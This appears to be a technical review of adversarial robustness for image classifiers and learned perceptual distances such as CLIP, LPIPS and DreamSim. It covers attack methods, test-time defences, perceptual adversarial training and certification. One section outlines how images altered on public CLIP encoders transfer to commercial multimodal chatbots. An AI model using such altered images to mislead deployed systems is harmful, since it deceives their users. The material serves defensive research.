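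The image of the fox with the note lies outside any pixel ball of the usual size, because the note changes some pixels a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues' ideal perceptual set also excludes it, as it does any other visible sticker. Whether a robustness set should include the image depends on the task. The note is irrelevant to classifying animals, but classifying medicine bottles requires reading the label, so a distance that ignores the task can't be right for both.

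Jia and colleagues also searched for natural-looking scenes that mislead classifiers. Their algorithm started with 20 descriptions of each of ten animals, then changed and recombined them over eight generations to find ones that made an image generator produce misclassified pictures. One example is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". CLIP classified 38.25% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. This is a worst-case search because it selects descriptions that cause errors, but it covers a very different set from a pixel ball.

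One weakness of this test is that the algorithm used CLIP itself to check that each picture still showed the right animal, by measuring the picture's similarity to a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". If CLIP is unreliable on these pictures, the check is too, and some of the errors may come from the generator drawing the wrong animal.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Many multimodal models use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, for example, passes the encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Because the encoder is public, an attacker can compute an altered image without access to the rest of the system. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, point out that a single altered image can affect many applications built on the same encoder.

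Altered images can also mislead models whose encoders the attacker has never seen. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained on similar data may learn the same faint patterns. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which such images compromised Google's Bard, a commercial chatbot.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) has since reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, using images computed on public CLIP-style encoders. An attack succeeded if the commercial model's description matched a different picture that the researchers had chosen in advance. The changes were as large as 16/255, four times the radius in the tests above, so careful viewers may notice some of them. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and the result doesn't settle how their successors would do. It does show that much larger models with far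 broader training than CLIP were still vulnerable in early 2025.

### Defences that use CLIP's own embedding

Some researchers think CLIP can be made robust without further training, because its embedding contains enough information to undo an attack. If they are right, the implicit form might still work with a small addition when the model is used.

Xing and colleagues introduced the *test-time counterattack*, or TTC. It starts from the idea that an attack traps an image's embedding in a small wrong region. The user who receives image x, which may or may not be attacked, computes a second change:

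δ = the change that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with no value moving by more than 4/255

Here f is CLIP's image encoder. The user then classifies x + δ. The method needs no label because it only pushes the embedding away from its current position. Attacked embeddings move unusually little under weak random noise, a pattern that Xing and colleagues call "false stability". To avoid spoiling unattacked images, TTC first adds such noise and counterattacks only if the embedding moves little.

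An embedding pushed away from a wrong region may not move towards the right one, so DOC, a method by Jiang and colleagues, searches more widely. At each step it adds a small random component at right angles to the gradient and carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. DOC raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0.00% to 38.14% at 4/255, compared with 30.25% for TTC. The average over 16 datasets rose from 0.06% to 31.02%. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by only about three points on average, but on ImageNet it fell from 59.72% to 41.91%.

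Other methods correct the embedding directly. AOM averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image and moves the original embedding to this average and slightly beyond. Defend-CLIP does the same, but only for images that seem to be attacked. ReACT-CLIP, by Malik and colleagues, adapts the strength of the correction to each image. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise and under stronger noise. The larger the relative increase, the more noise it uses for the copies. Kim and Um's *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) introduces MAC, another counterattack, which is guided by several altered views of the image.

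Malik and colleagues tested all these methods on ViT-B/32. The table gives average accuracy over 12 datasets.

| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| DOC | 62.9% | 43.7% | 32.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| MAC | 66.1% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
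| Defend-CLIP | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 10.6% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

### Why these figures are not robust accuracies

Some of these numbers can't be worst-case accuracies. AOM is more accurate under attack at 1/255 than without an attack, but an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so AOM's true robust accuracy at 1/255 can't be above 50.6%. MAC is more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255, but the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so MAC's true robust accuracy at 4/255 can't be above 23.7%.

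The reason is that the attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence. Malik and colleagues state that they compute every attack against plain CLIP and apply the defence afterwards, and that the studies of TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and Defend-CLIP do the same. Xing and colleagues also state that they assume an attacker unaware of TTC. Their supplement outlines an attack that takes the counterattack into account but gives no results for it. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier test-time defences are vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them, but they report no such attack on DOC.

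An attack on plain CLIP can help the defence. The attack pushes the embedding as directly as it can away from the correct label, so the direction of the push contains information about that label. Su and Balogh found this with their defence, ATAC, which flips and rotates the image, checks whether the embedding shifts consistently, and uses the average shift to correct the embedding. On CIFAR-10, ATAC's accuracy was 91.80% under attack and 79.39% without one. When they let the attack change pixel values by up to half of their full range, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from about 81% to 89%. When the attack instead aimed at a particular wrong label, which reveals less about the correct one, the average fell to 35%.

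The same effect can make a defence appear to fix CLIP's ordinary mistakes. Suppose CLIP classifies an unattacked image of a coyote as a fox. Attacking this image pushes it further from "coyote", and a defence that reverses the push may move it all the way into the coyote region, where it counts as correct. Malik and colleagues call this *label leakage*. With strong correction settings, it raised the apparent accuracy of AOM and Defend-CLIP to as much as 85.3% at 16/255, well above plain CLIP's 66.5% on unattacked images. When they applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them, almost none became correct.

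Malik and colleagues avoid label leakage in their table by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly. Under this rule, DOC's result on CIFAR-10 barely changes, from 38.14% to 37.73%, so leakage didn't produce the original result. But the rule doesn't remove the information that an attack leaves in correctly classified images, which probably explains why AOM still does better under attack.

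Su and Balogh also ran attacks that take the defence into account, again at 4/255 and on six datasets. TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.28%, and to 0.00% on photographs of pets and of cars. ATAC's fell from 76.67% to 7.21%. Su and Balogh describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness, and it is higher than plain CLIP's. But ATAC's own developers designed these attacks, the first against it, and better ones may lower its accuracy further.

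Nobody has shown that DOC would fall as far as TTC, but it is built on the same counterattack. Its 38.14% is therefore best read as protection against an attacker who downloads CLIP and doesn't suspect a defence. That protection has some value, since such attackers exist. ReACT-CLIP's flat 60% needs the same caution because its attackers didn't know about the noise tests or the correction.

These methods still rely on hand-specified sets, even against attackers who don't know about the defense. TTC and DOC limit their counterattacks to 4/255. Malik and colleagues chose ReACT-CLIP's correction strengths by attacking images from Caltech-256, another dataset of everyday objects, within ℓ∞ balls of four radii from 1/255 to 16/255.

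## Using a learned distance as the robustness set

Laidlaw and colleagues dropped the pixel bound and used a network's distance instead. Under their *neural perceptual threat model*, an altered image x̃ is a successful attack on a classifier f if

f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label of the original image x. The list φ(x) contains a network's activations from several layers, rescaled as in LPIPS. The distance d is the square root of LPIPS with all its weights at 1, so nobody had to fit it to human judgements.

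The network that computes φ can be the classifier itself, which makes the attack *self-bounded*, or a different network, which makes it *externally bounded*. A self-bounded set differs from one classifier to the next, so it can't be used to compare them. In their main tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to measure distance for every classifier they attacked.

### Searching the set

A pixel attack takes a step that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the robustness set. Both operations are harder when a network measures the size of the change to the image.

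Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), the first of two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, approximates both operations. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the matrix that describes how φ responds to a small change in each colour value. A small step δ then raises the loss by about gᵀδ and moves the image a distance of about ‖Jδ‖. The best step of length η solves

maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

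and it points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Suppose an image has only two values. Changing the first by 1 moves φ by 10, changing the second by 1 moves φ by 1 in another direction, and the loss rises equally fast with both. For η = 0.5, the best step changes the first value by 0.005 and the second by 0.498, and raises the loss by 0.50. A step along the plain gradient changes both values by 0.05 and raises the loss by only 0.10. PPGD therefore puts almost all of the change where the distance is least sensitive. This makes the attack strong, but it also means PPGD will exploit any place where the distance is less sensitive than it should be.

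For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries. PPGD avoids computing it by approximating the best step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of JᵀJ with a vector. If the step takes the image outside the set, PPGD can bring it back with a version of Newton's method that follows the gradient of the distance until d ≤ ε, usually in two or three iterations. It can also search along the straight line between the original and the altered image.

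The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the limit with a penalty:

maximise L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

L is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with distance beyond its boundary. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten, to a maximum of λ = 100, whenever the search ends outside the set. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back into the set.

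### Whether people noticed the changes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how visible these attacks are, along with five hand-specified ones. Three of the five each limit one measure of the change to the image: its ℓ∞ norm, its ℓ2 norm or the change in the numbers stored in a JPEG file. The other two are StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly in different directions, and ReColorAdv, which shifts its colours. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared original and altered photographs in the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used for LPIPS. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering each of the seven attacks at three strengths. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

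AlexNet's distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change, the highest of any distance tested. The calculation used averages for each attack, so it doesn't show how well the distance ranks individual pairs. Moayeri and Feizi analysed the same answers and describe the correlations for LPIPS, their SimCLR distance and even plain ℓ2 distance as comparable. Another advantage of the learned distances is that different kinds of attack get similar values. With pixel distance, some attacks need a much larger ε than others, and a ball that includes them all would be far too large for training.

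The match is weaker for images that an attacker has optimised against the distance. At the same limit of ε = 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. LPA may use more of the allowed distance, or be better at finding changes that AlexNet underrates. A limit on the learned distance therefore doesn't determine how visible a change will be. The ℓ∞ ball has a similar problem, since people noticed 11% of the changes at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

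### Training inside the set

*Perceptual adversarial training*, or PAT, replaces the pixel bound in Mądry and colleagues' formula with the condition d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a faster version of LPA because running the full attack on every training image would take too long. The faster version raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search and omits the final projection, so some training images end up outside the set. For ten steps, the self-bounded version runs the network forward 21 times and backward 11 times, compared with ten of each for a pixel attack. Self-bounded training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, took about five days on four GPUs.

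When the classifier measures distance with its own activations, the set changes as training adjusts the network. Training can shrink the set by making the activations respond more strongly to every change in the image, which leaves fewer images within ε. An external network avoids this, but its faults affect the set throughout training.

The table shows accuracies on ImageNet-100, with each attack at the medium strength from the human study (4/255 for ℓ∞). "All five" is the share of images a classifier gets right under every hand-specified attack. An ordinary network, not shown in the table, scored 89.1% on unaltered photographs, 2.4% under the recolouring attack and zero under each of the others.

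| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 ball | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.1% | 0.2% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
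| PAT, AlexNet's distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

The better PAT model kept 32.5% accuracy under all five attacks, none of which it had trained on, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained in a pixel ball. This is good evidence that a learned set can cover changes nobody specified, and that robustness inside it can carry over to new kinds of attack.

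The same model was 16.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered photographs, and about 11 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained for them. The version with AlexNet's distance, however, did about as well as the ℓ2-trained model on unaltered, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG images, and clearly better on the other two kinds.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) proposes the *competitiveness ratio*, which makes such mixed results easier to compare. It divides a model's accuracy under one attack by the best accuracy any model achieves under that attack. When this ratio is computed from the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, with models trained on a single attack included in the comparison, PAT with its own distance averages 77% over the five attacks, and its lowest ratio is 65%, for recolouring. The ℓ2 model averages 68%, with a lowest ratio of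 35%, and the ℓ∞ model averages 37%, with a lowest ratio of 7%.

### Compared with a longer list of rules

A developer who knows which attacks to expect could train on all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring), training at each step on whichever attack raised the loss most. The resulting network kept 21.4% accuracy under all four, compared with 21.9% for PAT with its own distance and 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet's. On unaltered images it scored 84.0%, compared with 82.4% and 71.6% for the two PAT models. Training on all four attacks therefore worked about as well as PAT with its own distance, the version that needs less compute, but took four times as long. PAT's main advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know the attacks in advance.

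PAT with AlexNet's distance had 64.5% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PAT did better because it had trained on a wider range of changes, and doubling the size of the spatial changes in training raised the other network's accuracy to 76.1%. Some of the apparent advantage of a learned set may therefore come from comparing it with hand-specified sets whose radius was too small.

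The wider training also helped with random changes. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on ImageNet-C's corruptions, divided by how much AlexNet loses. For the 100 classes, this ratio was 0.55 for ordinary training, 0.41 for ℓ2 training and 0.37 for PAT with its own distance.

### How much depends on the radius

The results are very sensitive to the choice of ε. When Laidlaw and colleagues projected the training images back into the set at ε = 0.5, as the formula requires, accuracy under all four CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Without the projection but with ε = 0.4, accuracy was 4.9%. They conclude that omitting the projection enlarges the set in practice. The reported robustness therefore applies to a somewhat larger set than the formula defines, and nobody has specified that set's exact limits.

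Nearly all of the loss came from the spatial attack. Accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks was slightly higher with projection, but accuracy under the spatial attack fell from 46.4% to 17.9%. The test attacks were also larger than the training attacks. Their average distance, measured with a PAT-trained network, was 0.88, 76% above the training limit of 0.5. With AlexNet, the average was 1.13, only 13% above the limit of 1. This smaller gap may explain why AlexNet's distance gave better results on CIFAR-10. Reducing AlexNet's limit to 0.7 lowered accuracy under all four attacks from 27.8% to 16.7%.

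The learned distance replaces many limits with one, ε. To set ε sensibly, developers still need to know roughly how far the attacks they care about will move an image, and this requires examples of the changes that the model must withstand.

### Attacks that defeat the trained models

At ε = 0.5, LPA bounded by AlexNet's distance lowered the accuracy of both ImageNet-100 PAT models, to 2.4% for the network trained with its own distance and 1.6% for the one trained with AlexNet's. The 2.4% is partly due to the mismatch between the training and test distances, since the same network kept 39.6% under LPA bounded by its own distance at the roughly equivalent limit of 0.25. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained with AlexNet's distance had no such mismatch. The fast attack used in training may be too weak to find the worst images in the set.

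Most of these failures are sensitivity errors, because people noticed only 27% of LPA's changes at this strength, and even a noticeable change usually leaves a photograph's class the same. PAT makes a classifier much more broadly robust, but not throughout the set that defines its training.

Dai and colleagues found a similar result for defences in general. They tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including attacks with a limit on LPIPS, at 20 strengths each. The models had improved on average, but under the worst attack every one was less accurate than random guessing. The worst-case accuracy depends on the strongest settings in the benchmark, since a large enough change defeats any classifier.

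The choice of network behind the distance also matters. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), Ghazanfari and colleagues made a version of LPIPS that resists small pixel attacks and used it to bound the PPGD and LPA attacks on CIFAR-10. They found a PAT-trained classifier relatively robust when ordinary LPIPS set the limit but "highly vulnerable" when the hardened version did. This doesn't prove that PAT had missed harmless images, because a hardened distance tends to grow more slowly as an image changes. The same ε may therefore allow larger changes, including some that alter what people see.

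Addepalli and colleagues found a more specific fault in AlexNet's distance. They wanted to train at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some attacks change what people see and others don't. The AlexNet distance failed to separate the two groups, but the distance from an adversarially trained network separated them well. They therefore kept the ℓ∞ ball and used the better distance inside it, alternating between two kinds of training step:

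- In one kind, the attack maximises the classification loss minus a multiple of LPIPS, so it favours changes that leave the picture looking much the same. The network learns to keep its answer.
- In the other, the attack ignores LPIPS and may make a frog look like a deer. The target is then a mixture of the network's answer on the original and its answer on a more strongly attacked version, so the network can become less certain of "frog".

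Addepalli and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255. Their distance worked because they had first trained its network on perturbations from a hand-specified set, so their result isn't evidence that such sets are unnecessary.

### From AlexNet to CLIP

Laidlaw and colleagues' best distance came from AlexNet, a small network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Their study therefore supports learned sets, but it doesn't test whether learning from web images and text makes them better. Since the study's attacks and training method also work with other neural distances, an experiment with CLIP would be easy to set up.

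No published study seems to have trained a classifier to be robust within a set defined by CLIP, DINO or DreamSim distance. Moayeri and Feizi came closest when they suggested training with SimCLR's distance, but they did not test the idea. They thought SimCLR's small embeddings gave it an advantage over LPIPS. Croce and colleagues studied CLIP's distance in detail, including versions made robust to attacks, but their aim was a better measure of similarity.

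A small embedding may also be a disadvantage. The embedding of CLIP ViT-B/32 has 512 numbers, so J would have 512 rows and 150,528 columns. A small change to the photograph in any of at least 150,016 independent directions would then leave the embedding unchanged, to first order, so the inverse of JᵀJ in PPGD's formula would not exist. AlexNet's φ has nearly half a million entries, so its size doesn't force such directions to exist.

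If the classifier were a separate ResNet-50, an attacker could use these directions to change its answer while keeping the CLIP distance near zero. The set would then include many sizable pixel changes, and training inside it might be hopeless. The approximation is inaccurate for large changes, so only an experiment could show how serious the problem is. Using activations from several of CLIP's layers, as LPIPS does with AlexNet, would probably help.

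### Learning the set from pairs of images

A learned set doesn't have to use a distance between images. Wong and Kolter trained a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers, a *code*, and produces an altered version of x. The robustness set contains everything the generator produces from codes of limited size:

S(x) = { g(μ(x) + u · σ(x), x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

The generator is part of a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of original and altered images in three steps:

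1. An encoder looks at both images and proposes a range of codes that might describe the alteration.
2. The generator tries to rebuild the altered image from the original and one of these codes.
3. Another network looks only at the original and predicts the codes' average, μ(x), and their spread, σ(x). Training penalises any difference between this prediction and the encoder's proposal.

Wong and Kolter proved that if training makes the penalty and the reconstruction error small enough, the set contains a close approximation of the real alterations.

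Attacks on this set are simple because they search over u instead of pixels. If u becomes longer than ε, rescaling it to length ε brings the image back into the set. Checking whether a given picture belongs to the set is harder because it requires searching for a code that reproduces the picture.

Wong and Kolter's main test used CIFAR-10 images with 12 severe corruptions, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, the 12 corruptions, and three corruptions absent from training, as well as under attacks within the learned set. The radii 3.9 and 10.2 correspond to the 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes for real corruptions.

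| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | New corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

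Unlike PAT, training inside the learned set barely lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The most likely reason is that the set is much narrower, because the generator only had to learn 12 kinds of change. ℓ∞ training never used fog or snow, but it protected better against attacks in this set than training on the corrupted images did. Wong and Kolter warn that the compared methods had different goals and data, and they didn't expect robustness to one set to carry over to another.

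They also trained a generator on photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 different lightings. Other networks then labelled every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. Under the worst lighting in the generator's set, a network trained on lightings from that set labelled 35.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. Under ordinary changes of lighting it did worse, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%. At the largest radius, the attacks began to cast dark shadows that hid the objects. Some of these images probably don't belong in a robustness set, because people might not recognise the materials either.

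This approach still depends on people deciding which changes are harmless, since they have to collect the pairs. For CIFAR-10, hand-written programs produced the fog and blur. The lighting set is more impressive because nobody wrote a formula for how light falls on a room, but someone still chose to vary the lighting. CLIP is appealing because it might supply such choices from its web training. A generator is more useful when developers already know which kind of change worries them and can photograph it.

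Wong and Kolter suggest trying other image generators in the same role. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, make more realistic pictures than the autoencoders of 2020. But they would slow adversarial training, since each step of the attack would have to pass through the whole generating process. Greater realism also wouldn't determine whether an altered image of a fox still shows a fox.

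### Proofs over a learned set

Some methods do give proofs over generator-based sets. Wong and Kolter adapted *randomised smoothing*, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered versions of an image and takes a majority vote. They added random noise with spread σ to the code instead of the pixels. If a share p of the noisy versions gets the winning label, with p above one half, the vote stays the same for every code within

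r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 3.19, for example, p has to be at least 0.89 for a radius of 3.9. Since p comes from 10,000 random samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At this noise level, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of test images for a radius of 3.9 and none for 10.2. Accuracy on unaltered images was 86.7%, about eight points below that of their adversarially trained network.

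Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, obtained proofs that don't rely on sampling. They joined the generator and the classifier into one network and used a solver to check whether any code within the radius δ could change the label. The generator's last layer uses a smooth S-shaped function that such solvers handle badly, so the method first encloses it between straight lines. If the solver finds no counterexample, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the method checks whether it also holds for the original function, and stops if it does. Otherwise, the method tightens the lines around that point and runs the solver again.

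Wu and colleagues tried this on small classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change. On MNIST, as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of images they could prove robust fell from 99 to 89 for brightness, from 51 to 1 for rotation, and from 76 to 0 for shear. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 84 to 11 for fog. Radii for different generators aren't comparable, so these numbers don't show which change is hardest. One advantage of the method is that people can look at a real counterexample and tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image.

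Progress on larger networks appears slow. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that again combines an MNIST classifier with a generator of sheared digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents the same method, says the method's main weaknesses are the limited capacity of solvers and the gap between the generator and reality. It recommends that people check the generated changes and the counterexamples.

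Ordinary classifiers seem to have no comparable proofs for sets defined by a distance such as LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) instead proves that a particular distance will still rank two images correctly after a limited pixel change.

One proof is almost trivial, because CLIP's zero-shot label depends only on the embedding and simple geometry gives the distance within which the label can't change. In the earlier fox and coyote example, this distance was about 0.034, so a set of that radius contains no image that CLIP would label "coyote". The guarantee is correct but circular, because the same embedding determines both the label and the set. An altered image that looks unchanged can still be outside the set. The embedding of Asperti's painting moved at least 0.33, about ten times that radius, when no colour value changed by more than 5% of its range.

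## How learned distances fail under attack

A learned distance can be wrong about a pair of images in two ways. First, it may be large even though people can hardly tell the images apart, as CLIP's distance was for Asperti's altered painting. The robustness set around the original is then too small, because it leaves out a harmless change. Training a classifier inside the set doesn't cover that change, so the classifier may still give a different answer for the altered image, which is a sensitivity error.

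The distance may also be small between two images in which people see different things. The robustness set is then too large, and training pushes the classifier to give both images the same label, which is an invariance error. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) searched for both kinds of failure in LPIPS and found both easily.

### How one distance makes both errors

When an image changes by a small δ, a network's features move by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the network's responses to each colour value. Suppose only two kinds of change are possible and J = diag(10, 0.1). Then

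‖Jδ‖² = (10 · δ₁)² + (0.1 · δ₂)²

The bound ‖Jδ‖ ≤ 1 allows a step of up to 0.1 in the first direction and up to 10 in the second. These limits depend only on the network, not on what people can see. If people start to notice a change in either direction at a size of 1, the bound excludes invisible steps between 0.1 and 1 in the first direction and allows visible steps between 1 and 10 in the second.

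Changing the bound doesn't help, because it only resizes the set, and the set's shape is wrong. A bound of 10 would include every invisible step in the first direction but also allow steps of up to 100 in the second. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would exclude every visible step in the second direction but allow steps of only up to 0.01 in the first.

The eigenvalues of JᵀJ in this example are 100 and 0.01. Their ratio is 10,000, so the longest allowed step is 100 times the shortest, the square root of that ratio. Kettunen and colleagues estimated the corresponding ratio for LPIPS on ten images. At a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels it averaged about 112 million, so for small changes the longest allowed step was roughly 10,000 times the shortest. People are also more sensitive to some changes than to others, so this unevenness isn't necessarily a fault, but it becomes one if the network's sensitive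 directions differ from people's.

### Faint changes that count as large

Croce and colleagues tested for the first error by attacking the two-alternative test. For each NIGHTS triplet, they searched for a change to the reference image, within 4/255, that would make the wrong alternative closer. They changed the reference because it affects both comparisons. CLIP ViT-B/16's score fell from 85.1% to 0.0%, and the other unmodified CLIP models also fell to 0.0%. DINO fell from 90.2% to 1.1% and DreamSim from 96.2% to 0.5%. These scores are far below chance, so the attack determined the answer on nearly every triplet. Laidlaw and colleagues found that people rarely notice pixel changes of this size.

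A small move of the embedding can flip an answer when the two alternatives are almost equally close, so a flipped answer doesn't show how far the embedding moved. In another attack, Croce and colleagues altered photographs of landmarks, again within 4/255, to move each embedding as far as possible from its starting point. They then used the altered photographs to search for other views of the same landmark. Precision fell close to zero for both CLIP and DreamSim, so the embeddings must have moved far enough for pictures of other places to rank above other views of the same landmark.

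Kettunen and colleagues measured how far an attack can move a photograph under LPIPS. They used the pixel distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy as a limit, then searched within that limit for the change that raised LPIPS most. With VGG as the network, the LPIPS distance between the altered photograph and its original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, a smaller network, it was 1.7 times the average. A set with ε large enough to include such a picture would also include typical photographs of other things, so no choice of ε could make the set usable. The researchers judged the altered pictures highly similar to the originals, but they didn't test this on other people. *R-LPIPS* also reports large LPIPS distances between images with the same content after changes of at most 0.05 per value.

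### Attacks on older measures, and transfer between distances

An attacker can mislead other distances as well as learned ones. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) compared several distances on BAPPS, using only the 12,227 triplets on which all five judges had agreed. They altered the patch closer to the reference until the distance ranked it as the further one. One attack took up to 30 small steps and changed each colour value by just under four levels at most. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the distance's output, not its gradients.

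The table shows the share of triplets that each distance ranked the same way people did, calculated from the reported counts. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are also distances based on neural networks.

| Distance | No attack | Small changes to all values | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (ℓ2) | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 0.1% | 57.7% |
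| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 10.5% | 30.8% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

The pixel distance is a useful baseline because a small change to the pixels can change it only slightly. Its 19-point loss must therefore come from triplets where the two patches were almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS with AlexNet lost 72 points under the same attack, and such near-ties alone are unlikely to explain that. DISTS lost only 19 points, so a learned distance doesn't have to be as fragile as LPIPS. But DISTS did much worse when one pixel changed, and its 72.4% under the first attack is only an upper bound, because Ghildyal and Liu found that larger steps made that attack stronger. They checked by eye that the changes were hard to see.

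They also tested whether images altered to change one distance's judgements change those of other distances. They attacked LPIPS with AlexNet by slightly bending image patches, and kept the 2,726 patches on which they could see no change. They then added 20 steps of pixel changes, also computed against LPIPS. The resulting patches overturned 43% of the correct judgements of LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those of DISTS and 12% of those of the pixel distance. They overturned only 11% for WaDIQaM-FR, but a direct attack had overturned nearly all of its judgements, so resistance to attacks computed against another distance is poor evidence of robustness.

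None of the distances in this comparison came from CLIP. The evidence on CLIP comes from Croce and colleagues, who used stronger attacks, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Different pictures that count as close

An attacker can find the second error by making a picture look as different as possible while keeping the distance small. Kettunen and colleagues did this with 30 photographs. They measured the LPIPS distance from each photograph to a slightly noisy copy, then changed the photograph to resemble a quite different one as closely as possible without exceeding that distance. With VGG, the results were on average 16 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies in pixel distance, but no further in LPIPS distance. Kettunen and colleagues describe some of them as wildly different from the originals, but again didn't ask other people to judge them.

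Croce and colleagues ran a related search on CLIP, called *feature inversion*. They started from a noisy grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a real photograph. If the encoder represented what people see, the search should produce something like the photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the examples are uninterpretable noise. Searching for an image that matches a sentence also produced mostly noise. These are examples, not a test of whether people recognise the images, but the noise is so unlike the photographs that it's hard to imagine anyone finding them similar.

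Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did test recognition. In vision science, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at one stage of a network. Feather and colleagues made them in three steps:

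1. They recorded the network's activations for a photograph at the chosen stage.
2. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched.
3. They kept the result only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of photographs, and if the network gave both images the same label.

Between 20 and 23 people took part in each visual experiment. They saw an image followed by a burst of noise, then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The main experiments covered ten networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised metamers from early stages well but did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages. The networks recognised the metamers as well as the photographs.

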